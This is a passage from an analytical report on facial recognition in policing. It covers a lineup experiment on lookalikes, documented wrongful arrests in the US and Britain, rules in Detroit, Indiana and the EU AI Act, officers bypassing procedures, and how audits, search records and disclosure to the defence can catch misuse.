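| Lookalike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% | 6.2 |

Participants picked the innocent lookalike more than twice as often when he came from the largest gallery. Some percentages in the paper differ by about one point between sections, but this doesn't affect the result.

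The smaller galleries probably made little difference because the researchers chose fillers who ranked 21st to 25th for similarity to the offender among the 5,000 images. The closest face in a random 500 of those images would typically rank about tenth among all 5,000, so the lookalike from the 500-image gallery was not much closer to the offender than the fillers were. Participants picked that lookalike 8.2 per cent of the time and each filler about 6.4 per cent. With the largest gallery, they picked the lookalike 20.2 per cent of the time and each filler about 8.5 per cent. The average ArcFace score between the lookalike and the offender also rose, from 0.18 with 500 images to 0.25 with 5,000 and 0.41 with 24,000.

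Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in wrong identifications, but their data only partly support this. Confidence was significantly higher with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one, but not significantly higher than with the 500-image one. These averages also combine people who picked the lookalike with people who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident people were about the lookalike.

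The increase in wrong choices is based on 21 picks of the lookalike in 104 lineups with the largest gallery. Those lineups used only six lookalikes, so one or two unusually convincing faces could account for much of the increase. The largest gallery also came from a later release of the photograph collection, so it differed from the other galleries in more than size.

Real witnesses may do better or worse. They usually haven't spent several minutes sorting photographs of the offender a minute before the lineup, so their memory is often poorer. But they may be more careful if they know their answer could send someone to jail. Police galleries can also be far larger than 24,000 photographs, with closer lookalikes.

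The results suggest that a lineup can add little evidence. If a suspect has an even chance of being the offender before the lineup, the participants' choices imply that being picked by a witness raises that chance to about 87 per cent when innocent suspects are lookalikes from the smallest gallery, but only 73 per cent when they are from the largest. If a poor search image leaves the suspect with only a 20 per cent chance of being the offender, being picked raises it to about 40 per cent with the largest gallery, so the suspect is still more likely to be innocent than guilty. These figures are approximate because they compare lineups that different participants saw, and two of the six offenders also differed.

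### Arrests after a face match and a lineup

The cases below show what police added to a face match before an arrest.

| Person | Force that sought the arrest | What police added to the match | Time in custody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | A lineup | 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | A lineup | 11 hours |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | A lineup | One night |
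| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | Lineups with two people | 86 days |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | Disputed | About six months |
| Alvi Choudhury | Thames Valley, England | Nothing, on his solicitor's account, except officers' review of the match | Almost 10 hours |

Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters. Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes this as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face match. The Michigan State Police had compared a still from a shop camera with about 49 million photographs, which produced 243 candidates. An examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driver's licence photograph of Williams.

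A poor image can push the right person down the list, so the rank alone doesn't prove that the examiner was careless. But the software scored eight other photographs as more similar, which gave detectives a particular reason to look for other evidence. Instead, they put Williams's old photograph in a lineup, and the witness picked him.

In Woodruff's case, a search after a carjacking returned an old booking photograph. For the lineup, detectives instead used an old driver's licence photograph, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, which the victim had not mentioned when describing the culprit. Officers could have noticed this discrepancy at her door and should have stopped the arrest. Woodruff sued the police and lost, according to an Associated Press report cited by Argueta and colleagues.

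Dillon's case began in November 2023, when a man reportedly tried to lure a girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The sheriff's office in neighbouring Jacksonville ran a still from the restaurant's camera through a facial recognition system, which flagged Dillon as a "93% match". An employee then picked him from a lineup. Police used the match and the employee's choice to get a warrant, according to WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

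Police had several reasons to doubt that Dillon was the offender. He lived about 300 miles away, but an employee had said the suspect was a "regular". A search of number-plate cameras found no trace of his car near the restaurant at the time, though this was only weak evidence in his favour because cameras miss cars and he could have used another one. When an officer phoned him in 2023, Dillon said that skin cancer had left a scar from his hairline to his nose. Police could have compared the scar with the footage, or at least met him before asking for a warrant. They arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

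In April 2025, a man bought a car in a Jacksonville grocery store's car park and then learned that it was stolen. The sheriff's office ran a facial recognition search on footage of the seller, which returned Richardson as an 85 per cent match. Investigators showed lineups to the buyer and his brother. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed he had been at work during the sale. One call to his employer could have revealed this. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

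### Arrests without a lineup

Avoiding a lineup doesn't help if detectives rely on their own comparison of the pictures instead. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator sent a picture of the fraudster to an email list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. Detectives compared the pictures and thought the two women looked alike.

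A bank investigator told police in one county that a woman's name had come from facial recognition. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case, according to Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal campaign group. All three forces' suspicions came from one search, so they did not corroborate each other, though they could appear to. Before relying on another force's suspicion, a detective should ask how that force got the name.

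Fargo detective Lucas Heck also received a match from another force, the police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had run the search. He used the result to seek a nationwide warrant for Lipps, who lived in Tennessee. Federal marshals arrested her in July 2025. Her lawyer later produced bank records showing that she was in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

According to Wendela in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing*, Lipps also alleges in her complaint that the search result was connected to a fake identity document used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief. If so, even a correct match might have shown only whose picture was on the document. According to the complaint, no bank witness had identified her.

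In Britain, Thames Valley Police asked for Choudhury's arrest after a search linked his custody photograph to a CCTV still of a burglar in Milton Keynes. He lived over 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photograph was more than four years old and in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. Hampshire officers arrested him, and the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed he was not the man in the picture.

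Choudhury's solicitor, Iain Gould, who is suing the police on his behalf, gives this account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*. Gould points out that in laboratory tests the national software made more false matches for Asian men. That may have contributed, but one case can't show why the software matched Choudhury. A video call before the arrest might have revealed the mistake as quickly as the interview did.

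Some officers find evidence against a match and explain it away. In 2023 a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned. Killinger had several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, including a Nevada driver's licence with his photograph. The officer suspected that someone at the state's licensing department was helping Killinger, and arrested him. The officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

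### When the match is right and the inference is wrong

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested another innocent man after the software correctly identified him. A sex offender, Richard Steven Cook, had copied two photographs from the man's Facebook page and sent them through a dating app to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. Police searched with the photographs and arrested the man they showed. After he posted bail, a court made him live apart from his children, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

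Even a perfect algorithm and a perfect reviewer would have given the same answer, because the photographs showed whose face the offender had used, not who had sent the messages. The investigator needed evidence about the account, such as the phone or internet connection behind it, or the identity of whoever turned up at an arranged meeting. The same problem arises with fake identity documents, stolen profile pictures and any other image that an offender supplies. These images are often sharp and well lit, so the face match may look particularly convincing.

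A correct match from CCTV footage can also lead investigators to suspect the wrong person, because the camera may have filmed a customer who was in the shop but had nothing to do with the theft. Investigators therefore have to establish who is in the picture and, separately, what that person did.

### How police explain the mistakes

The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs the system that produced Dillon's name. In response to his lawsuit, the office said that the system's results are "never 'matches'" and that officers must investigate independently. It blamed "a people problem" and argued that liability rests solely with any officer who treated the result as probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. It also said that its agreement with Jacksonville Beach required officers to be trained before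 using the system.

The office is right that the software didn't apply for a warrant, but officers can easily read a figure such as "93%" as a probability. As Dillon's lawyers point out, the system also returns candidates when the offender is not in the gallery, so false leads are a normal result of using it. The office could reduce the harm by cutting off agencies that arrest people without corroboration. It has considerable influence because 221 agencies have access to the system.

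Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said about Dillon's case that he would probably throw a detective out of his office for offering a face match as probable cause. After Richardson's case, the sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that facial recognition had been the deciding factor. But the only other investigative step that Reason identified was the lineups, which depended on the match.

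Fargo and its detective deny breaking the law. In their November 2026 answer to Lipps's lawsuit, they said that investigators had used other methods alongside facial recognition, and they denied that the detective had failed to investigate further. They also acknowledged that the department had no written policy or in-house training on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The court will need to know what the other methods were and whether any of them linked Lipps to Fargo.

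Detroit police said that only general policies on technology and arrests applied when they arrested Williams. They have since introduced a specific policy that requires three independent approvals, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Woodruff was arrested three years after Williams, so rules about who approves a match were evidently not enough without a rule about other evidence.

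### How many wrongful arrests are known

At least 17 people in the United States are publicly known to have been arrested this way. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in spring 2026, and Richardson brings the count to 15. The other two are Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky led to a ruling that November, and the Jacksonville man whose photographs Cook had copied. The count is 16 if the Jacksonville man is excluded because the software identified him correctly.

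Lineups contributed to at least seven of the first 14 arrests. Many of the people arrested differed visibly from the offender. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. In Nijeer Parks's case, police didn't wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

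Nobody knows how many arrests have followed a face search, so the count of seventeen wrongful arrests can't be converted into an error rate. It would be 1.7 per cent of 1,000 arrests but only 0.017 per cent of 100,000. The true number of wrongful arrests is also unknown, because defendants may never learn that police used facial recognition and some innocent people may plead guilty. Phil Mayor, an ACLU lawyer, said that people often face strong pressure to plead guilty after a face match and a lineup, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

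Police records suggest that uncorroborated arrests are much more common than the known mistakes. The *Washington Post* asked departments about cases in which facial recognition led to arrests. According to Biometric Update, 15 of the 23 departments with detailed enough records had arrested suspects without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Many of those suspects may have been guilty. The departments that shared records may also differ from the rest, so the figure can't show how often American police make such arrests.

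### What American courts require

On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio continue his lawsuit against the detective who sought his arrest. Judge Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied the detective immunity at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

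A man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and facial recognition software linked his face to Osorio's booking photograph. In the document supporting the arrest, the detective wrote that he had found the photograph using "investigative tools". Osorio was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque. Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The police department's policy already required investigation beyond a face match to establish probable cause.

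The judge had to assume at this stage that Osorio's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the detective broke the law. Other courts don't have to follow it. The ruling also leaves open what counts as corroboration, so a detective who had added a lineup could argue that the lineup corroborated the match.

### Detroit's rules after Williams's case

Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams restricts how detectives use face matches and lineups. Under the police directive attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), detectives may not request a warrant or make an arrest based only on a face match and a lineup. They need "additional independent reliable evidence", and they also need such evidence before holding the lineup.

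The directive gives phone data, DNA, a timeline and eyewitness testimony as examples of other investigative methods. Eyewitness testimony is independent evidence if, for example, a neighbour saw a man she already knew running from the house, but not if a witness saw a stranger and later picked the software's candidate.

When a lineup goes ahead, police may not use the photograph that the search returned, and they may not tell the witness about the search. They must show one photograph at a time and record the witness's confidence, according to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). The officer showing the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect. These rules help prevent officers from steering the witness, but they don't make the suspect look less like the offender. Woodruff's lineup used a different photograph of her, and the Notre Dame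 participants saw the photographs one at a time, so the requirement to find other evidence first matters most.

Before seeking a warrant, a detective must document that evidence and get approval from two supervisors. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor receives the search forms, which must record the original probe image, any edits, and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database. That count can help identify a weak match. If the database holds six photographs of the candidate and only one ranks highly, the resemblance may come from that picture's lighting or angle rather than the face. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that this pattern can indicate that the offender isn't in the database.

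The settlement also required an audit of arrests since 2017 that followed a face search. Police had to notify prosecutors of any case that rested only on a match, or on a match and a lineup. A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city agreed not to weaken the protections for four years.

Detroit police now use face searches much less, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*.

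| Year | Searches by Detroit police |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Searches had already fallen before 2024, so the settlement can't explain the whole decline. In August 2023, after Woodruff sued, the police chief announced stricter rules and demanded other evidence that a suspect had the "means, ability and opportunity" to commit the crime. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead.

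A member of the city's police board welcomed the low numbers and said facial recognition should be a last resort. A critic could reply that police may be leaving violent crimes unsolved. To settle this, Detroit would need to publish more than search totals. It would need to report how many of its earlier leads produced suspects whom other evidence confirmed, and how many serious crimes now go without a search because of the rules.

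### Indiana's lineup law

Indiana put a similar protection into state law. Under Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026), police who use facial recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless "other evidence" supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues say the law took effect in 2026, but Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025) gives the official date as 1 July 2025.

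Indiana's wording is weaker than Detroit's. Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025) shows that the original bill required a basis for suspicion "independent of" the face search, and that a committee replaced this with other evidence "in addition to" the search. A detective might therefore argue that a candidate's record for similar crimes is enough, even though the detective looked it up only because of the match. The law also doesn't say how strong the other evidence must be.

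The facial recognition rule covers lineups but not arrests. It would have prevented the lineups in the Detroit and Jacksonville cases if police had no other evidence. It wouldn't have stopped detectives from relying on their own comparison, as they did with Kimberlee Williams. Constitutional limits on arrests would still apply.

Indiana also requires the suspect's lineup photograph to be recent and, as far as practicable, to resemble their appearance at the time of the offence (Indiana Code, *Use of photographs in a lineup* (2026)). This rule would have excluded the old licence photographs of Williams and Woodruff. A recent picture could help a witness notice that the suspect is the wrong person, although it could also make an innocent lookalike more convincing. If police break the lineup rules, a defendant can use the breach to support a claim of mistaken identification (Indiana Code (2026)),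 but it doesn't automatically exclude the witness's evidence.

### Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act

Article 26(10) covers searches that use recorded images to identify people at a distance. It bars police from making a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. An arrest would normally be such a decision. Police must also link each search to a specific crime, the threat of a crime, or a missing person, and record the search in the case file.

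When police use such a system to search for a suspect or convicted person, they must get approval from a judge or another authority whose decisions a court can review, and they can request it up to 48 hours after the search. They don't need approval to initially identify a possible suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A search with a CCTV still of an unknown burglar would often fall within this exception. The duties are due to apply from 2 December 2027, as is the Act's two-person check.

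If a rule bars arrests based "solely" on a face match, police could argue that it still allows an arrest based on a match and a witness's choice from a lineup, even though the software helped to create that lineup. Detroit has closed this gap.

| Rule | Is other evidence required before a lineup? | Can a match and a lineup justify an arrest? | If police break the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detroit | Yes | No | An officer can lose their job, and a court can enforce the settlement |
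| Indiana | Yes | The lineup law doesn't say | A defendant can use the breach to challenge the identification |
| EU AI Act | No | Arguably | The consequences depend partly on national law |

The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state's police to say in their policy that a lineup held after a face search does not count as the "additional, independently obtained evidence" that Maryland law requires. A national rule under the EU Act could close the same gap by requiring evidence that police could have obtained without knowing whom the software had picked.

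## When officers skip or go round the procedure, and how audits find out

When detectives built their case against Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis policy already described face match results as "nonscientific" and barred officers from basing any decision on them alone. The software's manual specified a high-quality image, but the detectives searched with a blurred still of a man in a hood and a surgical mask.

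Eight months after the assault, police showed a lineup to the victim, who had repeatedly told them that a brain injury had left him with almost no memory of the attack. He pointed to someone other than Gatlin, then said he wasn't sure. A detective encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. The lead detective later admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect, according to the Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

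The detectives ignored the manual, the policy and the normal rules for lineups, although all three were in writing. In other cases officers have avoided the official system altogether, which is much harder for an auditor to detect.

### Treating a lead as evidence

Gatlin's arrest was not unusual. In the same investigation, the Washington Post obtained records from 40 American police departments, 23 of which gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Of those 23, 15 had arrested people without independent evidence, and most of those arrests contradicted the department's own policy. Because the other 17 departments' records were unclear, the share of all 40 could be anywhere from 38 to 80 per cent. These are counts of departments, so they don't show what proportion of arrests lacked independent evidence.

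Some officers wrote about the software's suggestion as if it were conclusive. One called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" in a police report. Another wrote in a report that the software had let police "immediately and unquestionably" identify a thief.

Some departments defended the practice by saying that officers can tell whether two photographs show the same person, but an officer's own comparison does not corroborate a match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four arrests without independent corroboration. One of the four pleaded guilty to theft, and the other cases were still open in early 2025. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, said that officers must be allowed to use common sense.

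### Alerts that bypassed the examiners in New Orleans

A 2022 ordinance in New Orleans let police use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send the picture to a state centre, where trained examiners reviewed the results.

In May 2025 the newspaper reported that officers had been getting matches by another route since early 2023. Project NOLA, a private non-profit, ran more than 200 cameras with facial recognition. When a camera picked out someone on the organisation's watchlist, an app sent an alert straight to officers' phones. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, some for non-violent offences.

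The officers had skipped the trained reviewer and used a tool the city had not approved. Most of the police reports the newspaper could examine did not mention the match, and the department included none of these arrests in its required reports to the city council.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, stopped the automatic alerts in April 2025 while the department checked whether they complied with the ordinance. The department said it did not own or manage the system. That is a weak defence, because the ordinance was meant to control what officers did with a match, and they could make the same mistaken arrest whoever owned the camera. The council later considered a proposal to legalise live facial recognition.

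An alert on a phone is quicker than a request to a state centre. That may be why officers used the app, but the department did not give speed as its reason.

### Asking another force to run the search

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019, and Austin, Texas, restricted its police's use of it in 2020. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that officers in both cities had since asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

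San Francisco officers made at least five such requests, none of which produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests broke the city's ordinance and that the department had not authorised them. The city took no action against the department, and the spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone.

Austin officers received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a nearby town. An Austin officer replied "That's him!" to one of the results, and police later charged the man with aggravated assault.

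An auditor who read only Austin's search log would have found nothing, because Leander ran the searches. The force that runs a search for someone else should therefore record who asked, for which case and under what authority. It could also refuse requests from cities with a ban. San Francisco's five requests came to light in a summary the department gave the city's supervisors, so a duty to report can expose violations even when breaking the rule carries no penalty.

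### Leaving the search out of the file

The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". It didn't mention facial recognition, which his lawyer found mentioned in a police report. The detective in Osorio's case used the similarly vague phrase "investigative tools".

An officer who leaves the search out of a court document can mislead a judge, but a defence lawyer may still discover it if it was recorded elsewhere. Without any record, the lawyer may be unable to discover it. Big Brother Watch, summarising the British inspectorate's 2026 report, says forces were not recording how they used the technology, so people could become suspects without a documented reason.

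American police often have no legal duty to disclose a facial recognition search. The Washington Post found that in early 2025 only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to do so.

### Whether poor images lead to shortcuts

Blurred pictures that yield nothing under the official procedure explain fewer of the documented cases of officers bypassing it than one might expect.

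| Case | What explains the departure | Did a poor image prompt it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York detectives search with Woody Harrelson's photograph | The real image had returned no useful match | Yes |
| St. Louis detectives search with a hooded, masked face and coach the witness | They had run out of other leads | Partly |
| New Orleans officers act on private alerts | Probably speed, though the department didn't say so | No, because they had no probe image to submit |
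| San Francisco and Austin officers ask other forces | Their own cities restricted searches | Unknown |
| Florence officers arrest without corroboration | The prosecutor trusts their judgement | Unknown |
| British investigators fail to corroborate matches | Weak training and guidance | Only supposed |

The New York case is the clearest, because the detectives changed their method after the poor image failed. In St. Louis, the detective struggled to identify anyone from the grainy video, so he tried facial recognition months later. The poor image helps explain the search, but not why a detective then coached a witness who could hardly remember the attack. The judge thought the detective had been overzealous in trying to solve the crime.

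Better cameras would therefore remove some of the temptation but would not prevent most of these departures from procedure. A sharp image may even make an officer more willing to skip corroboration.

### What British inspectors found in 2026

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how police use retrospective searches. Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven forces, including the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police and Northumbria, in March and April 2026. They published their report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, in November 2026.

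Inspectors found that experienced investigators generally understood that a match needs corroboration. Less experienced investigators often understood this less well, and some didn't know that a match is intelligence rather than evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied on the software so heavily that they took "inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

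Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update, so candidates most often go to the people least likely to know what to do with them. To address this, a force could have the operator who returns a match ask what other evidence the investigator has, and require a supervisor to approve any arrest that follows.

*Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a press notice from the inspectorate HMICFRS, attributes these misunderstandings to uneven training and guidance. Some forces had their own policies and safeguards, while others relied on limited national guidance. The notice doesn't mention poor images as a cause.

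"A small number of cases" can't be read as an error rate, because inspectors visited only seven of the territorial and specialist forces and would have missed some departures from procedure where records had gaps. Forces also could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. After an earlier inspectorate report urged them to search more, they did so without collecting the information needed to judge whether the extra searches helped.

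Inspectors also found custody photographs that police should have deleted but could still search. The force departed from the procedure here, rather than the investigator, who cannot tell from the candidate list that a photograph should have been deleted. A wrongly retained photograph can make an innocent person a candidate even when everyone involved in the search follows the procedure.

Amanda Blakeman, the NPCC's lead for the Police National Database, replied that police were already strengthening training, supervision and performance monitoring.

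### What database users know about the rule

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection. It had 779 respondents, or 13 per cent of those eligible.

A facial recognition match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this, Biometric Update reports. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any facial recognition training in the past year.

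About 260 people could not correctly state the most important rule about the result. The Home Office should report separately how many were unsure and how many were wrong, because people who are unsure may ask a colleague, while those who don't realise they are wrong have no reason to.

The respondents may not be typical, because most of those eligible did not answer and people with a particular interest in the technology may have been more likely to. The survey also covers database users, the main audience for the existing training. Many investigators receive results without searching the database themselves, and they may know less, as the inspectors' findings about less experienced investigators suggest.

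These answers suggest that many British officers may have departed from the procedure because they did not know it. Refresher training could correct this cheaply, but St. Louis County police also say that they train officers to find independent evidence, and training does little to stop an officer who knows the rule and expects nobody to check.

### How many files police audit

Forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their retrospective search records. The inspectorate's report cites NPCC figures on how many forces did so, and LBC lists them.

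| Audit record | Forces |
| --- | --- |
| Audited the required number of files | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

The table adds up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. The figure of two forces is a little unfair, because another ten did more than the rule required. The other 31 could not show that they had done the audit, though some of the 22 with missing or incomplete returns may have checked files without reporting it properly.

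A force that does audit 1 per cent of its files may still find very little. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than 1,000. Suppose officers break the procedure in one search out of every 200, and an auditor who reads the file always notices. If the auditor picks *n* files at random, the chance of finding at least one departure is:

chance of finding a departure = 1 − 0.995^*n*

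| Searches a year | Departures | Files audited | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 | 125 | 250 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 25 | 50 | 22% |
| 800 | 4 | 8 | 4% |

Audits of the smallest force in this example would typically go more than 20 years without finding a violation, so clean audits there would provide almost no evidence that officers follow the rules.

With a random sample, auditors also spend most of their time on searches that harmed nobody, such as those that returned no candidates. A force could instead read every file in which a facial search led to an arrest, a lineup or a search of someone's home, then add a random sample of the rest. If 800 facial searches led to 30 arrests, one person could read all 30 arrest files in a few days. The random sample would still be useful, because officers might not record that an arrest came from a facial search.

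No sample of database records would reveal a search that an officer ran on a private app or asked another force to run as a favour. To find those searches, an auditor has to start with arrests and ask how police first got the suspect's name. The auditor could also look through officers' emails for requests to other agencies and check which face search websites police computers have visited.

The inspectorate has recommended that officials review the audit requirements by 30 June 2027, and that every force have a policy by about the same time. It also wants the NPCC to set requirements for management information by the end of 2027. Until then, a force can make thousands of searches without knowing how many produced a correct lead.

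### The Information Commissioner's audits

The ICO audits whether police handle personal information lawfully. Its *Facial recognition in policing*, published in August 2026, summarises five audits covering South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the software.

The UK ICO's audits led to 107 recommendations, of which police forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Compliance was generally better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. This may be because a live deployment is a public event with a plan and a team, while a retrospective search can be one of hundreds of requests handled in an office.

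Greater Manchester Police received a "limited" rating for retrospective searches, the lowest reported for the two forces whose audits came out that month. It had not defined who was responsible for what, and it had no policy for searching the Police National Database, so officers there had no written force procedure to break when they searched it. West Yorkshire Police received a "reasonable" rating for both kinds of search, and the inspectorate separately praised its FaceReveal software, which manages and analyses search cases.

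The ICO told forces to keep clear records of what personal information they use, where it comes from and who receives it. It also recommended comprehensive logs, regular accuracy checks and standards for image quality. An image standard would let auditors check whether officers had used suitable images. Without one, an officer who searches with a very poor image breaks no rule.

Essex Police had paused its live cameras before the ICO's audit, after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) advises every force to test routinely for discriminatory results, whether they come from the software or from the choice of people on the watchlist.

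These audits are better evidence about paperwork than about wrongful arrests, because a force can have a lawful basis, a privacy assessment and a tidy log, and still arrest someone on a match alone. The forces also agreed to be audited, so they may be better organised than the rest. Computer Weekly points out that the published summary for South Wales and Gwent gave the priority of each recommendation and the type of search it concerned, but no specifics, so the public cannot examine the details.

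Scotland has a similar gap in its records. According to Computer Weekly, a review there recommended that Police Scotland write a dedicated policy for retrospective searches, assess what training its staff need and collect better data on whether the searches work.

### What a usable record contains

An auditor needs enough information to reconstruct the search without relying on the officer's memory. The auditor can use each item in the record to detect a different departure from the procedure.

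| Item | What it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Who requested the search, who ran it, and which software and gallery they used | A favour from another force or an unapproved tool |
| Original probe image | A face too poor to compare, or a photograph of someone else |
| Every edit, with the edited image | Pasted, mirrored or invented features |
| Threshold and maximum number of candidates | A setting that someone relaxed after an empty result |
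| Full candidate list, with scores and ranks | A choice from far down the list, or a similar candidate whom nobody investigated |
| Each reviewer's opinion, with the time | A missing check, or a check made after the arrest |
| Later evidence, with its source and date | An arrest based on the match alone, or on the match and a lineup |
| Outcome | A wrong lead, including one that never reached court |

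The time of each entry in the record matters as much as its content. Suppose a detective in the shop theft example searches at a threshold of 0.85, gets no candidates, and ten minutes later lowers it to 0.60 and gets A and B. A reviewer marks A "inconclusive" at 10.20, officers arrest him at 11.30, and a second reviewer writes "match" at 14.00. If the file listed only the second search and the final opinion, officers would appear to have followed the procedure. The full record would show that the detective lowered the threshold to get a name, and that officers made the arrest when the only review so far was inconclusive.

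The software should automatically record the settings, candidates and time of each search, because an officer who breaks a rule is unlikely to document it. It should also record searches that returned nothing. If an officer searched with nine frames and only the ninth returned a name, a record of the ninth alone would make the match look stronger than it was.

Reviewers have to write down their reasons themselves, and they should do so when they make the comparison. Jennifer Coulson, the Michigan examiner who wrongly picked Robert Williams, explained her choice in a deposition in 2023, three years after his arrest. According to the Washington Post, she cited his "facial hair growth pattern", the thickness of his lips and cheeks, and the visible whites of his eyes. Facial hair is easy to change, lips change with expression, cheeks change with weight, and nearly everyone's eyes show some white.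 If she had written those reasons down during the comparison, a colleague could have challenged them before detectives arranged the lineup.

Keeping the full list creates a privacy problem because most of the people on it have nothing to do with the crime. The Home Office's immigration procedure tells officers to delete irrelevant photographs immediately. Police could protect privacy and still allow audits by keeping the list in a sealed file that investigators cannot browse. Keeping only each photograph's reference number would be less intrusive, but the number would be useless if police later deleted the photograph from the gallery.

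Police forces need outcome data most and seem least able to supply it. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. A proper outcome record would show whether other evidence confirmed the lead, contradicted it or left it unresolved, because recording only "arrest" would count Gatlin's case as a success.

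### What disclosure to the defence adds

A defence lawyer has a stronger reason than an internal auditor to look for mistakes, and examines one case in depth rather than a sample of cases. Gatlin's lawyer, Brooke Lima, first learned that police used facial recognition from the police report. She studied how the technology worked, consulted an expert and argued that the image was too poor to produce a reliable match.

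The decisive evidence was a body-camera recording of the lineup. Both sides had a police report that mentioned the recording, but the prosecutor learned of the recording only when an officer referred to it in a deposition months after the arrest. The judge watched it at a hearing in February 2024 and immediately excluded the witness's identification. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

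Disclosure therefore has to include the material itself, not just a statement that it exists. With the original image, the defence can ask an independent examiner whether it was good enough to compare. The full candidate list may reveal another plausible suspect, and the reviewers' notes may show that one of them had doubts. The record of later evidence lets a lawyer check whether another police force's suspicion came from the same search.

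Police might object that disclosure could reveal their methods, or that a lead is irrelevant once the prosecution has other evidence. The objection has some force when DNA from the scene matches the defendant, but much less when the other evidence is a lineup. The court cannot judge the witness's choice without knowing that software picked the suspect for resembling the offender.

In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably be expected to undermine their case or help the defence. They cannot disclose a search that the force never recorded or that the investigator doesn't tell them about. Forces could require every file sent to prosecutors to include the search record, as Detroit does.

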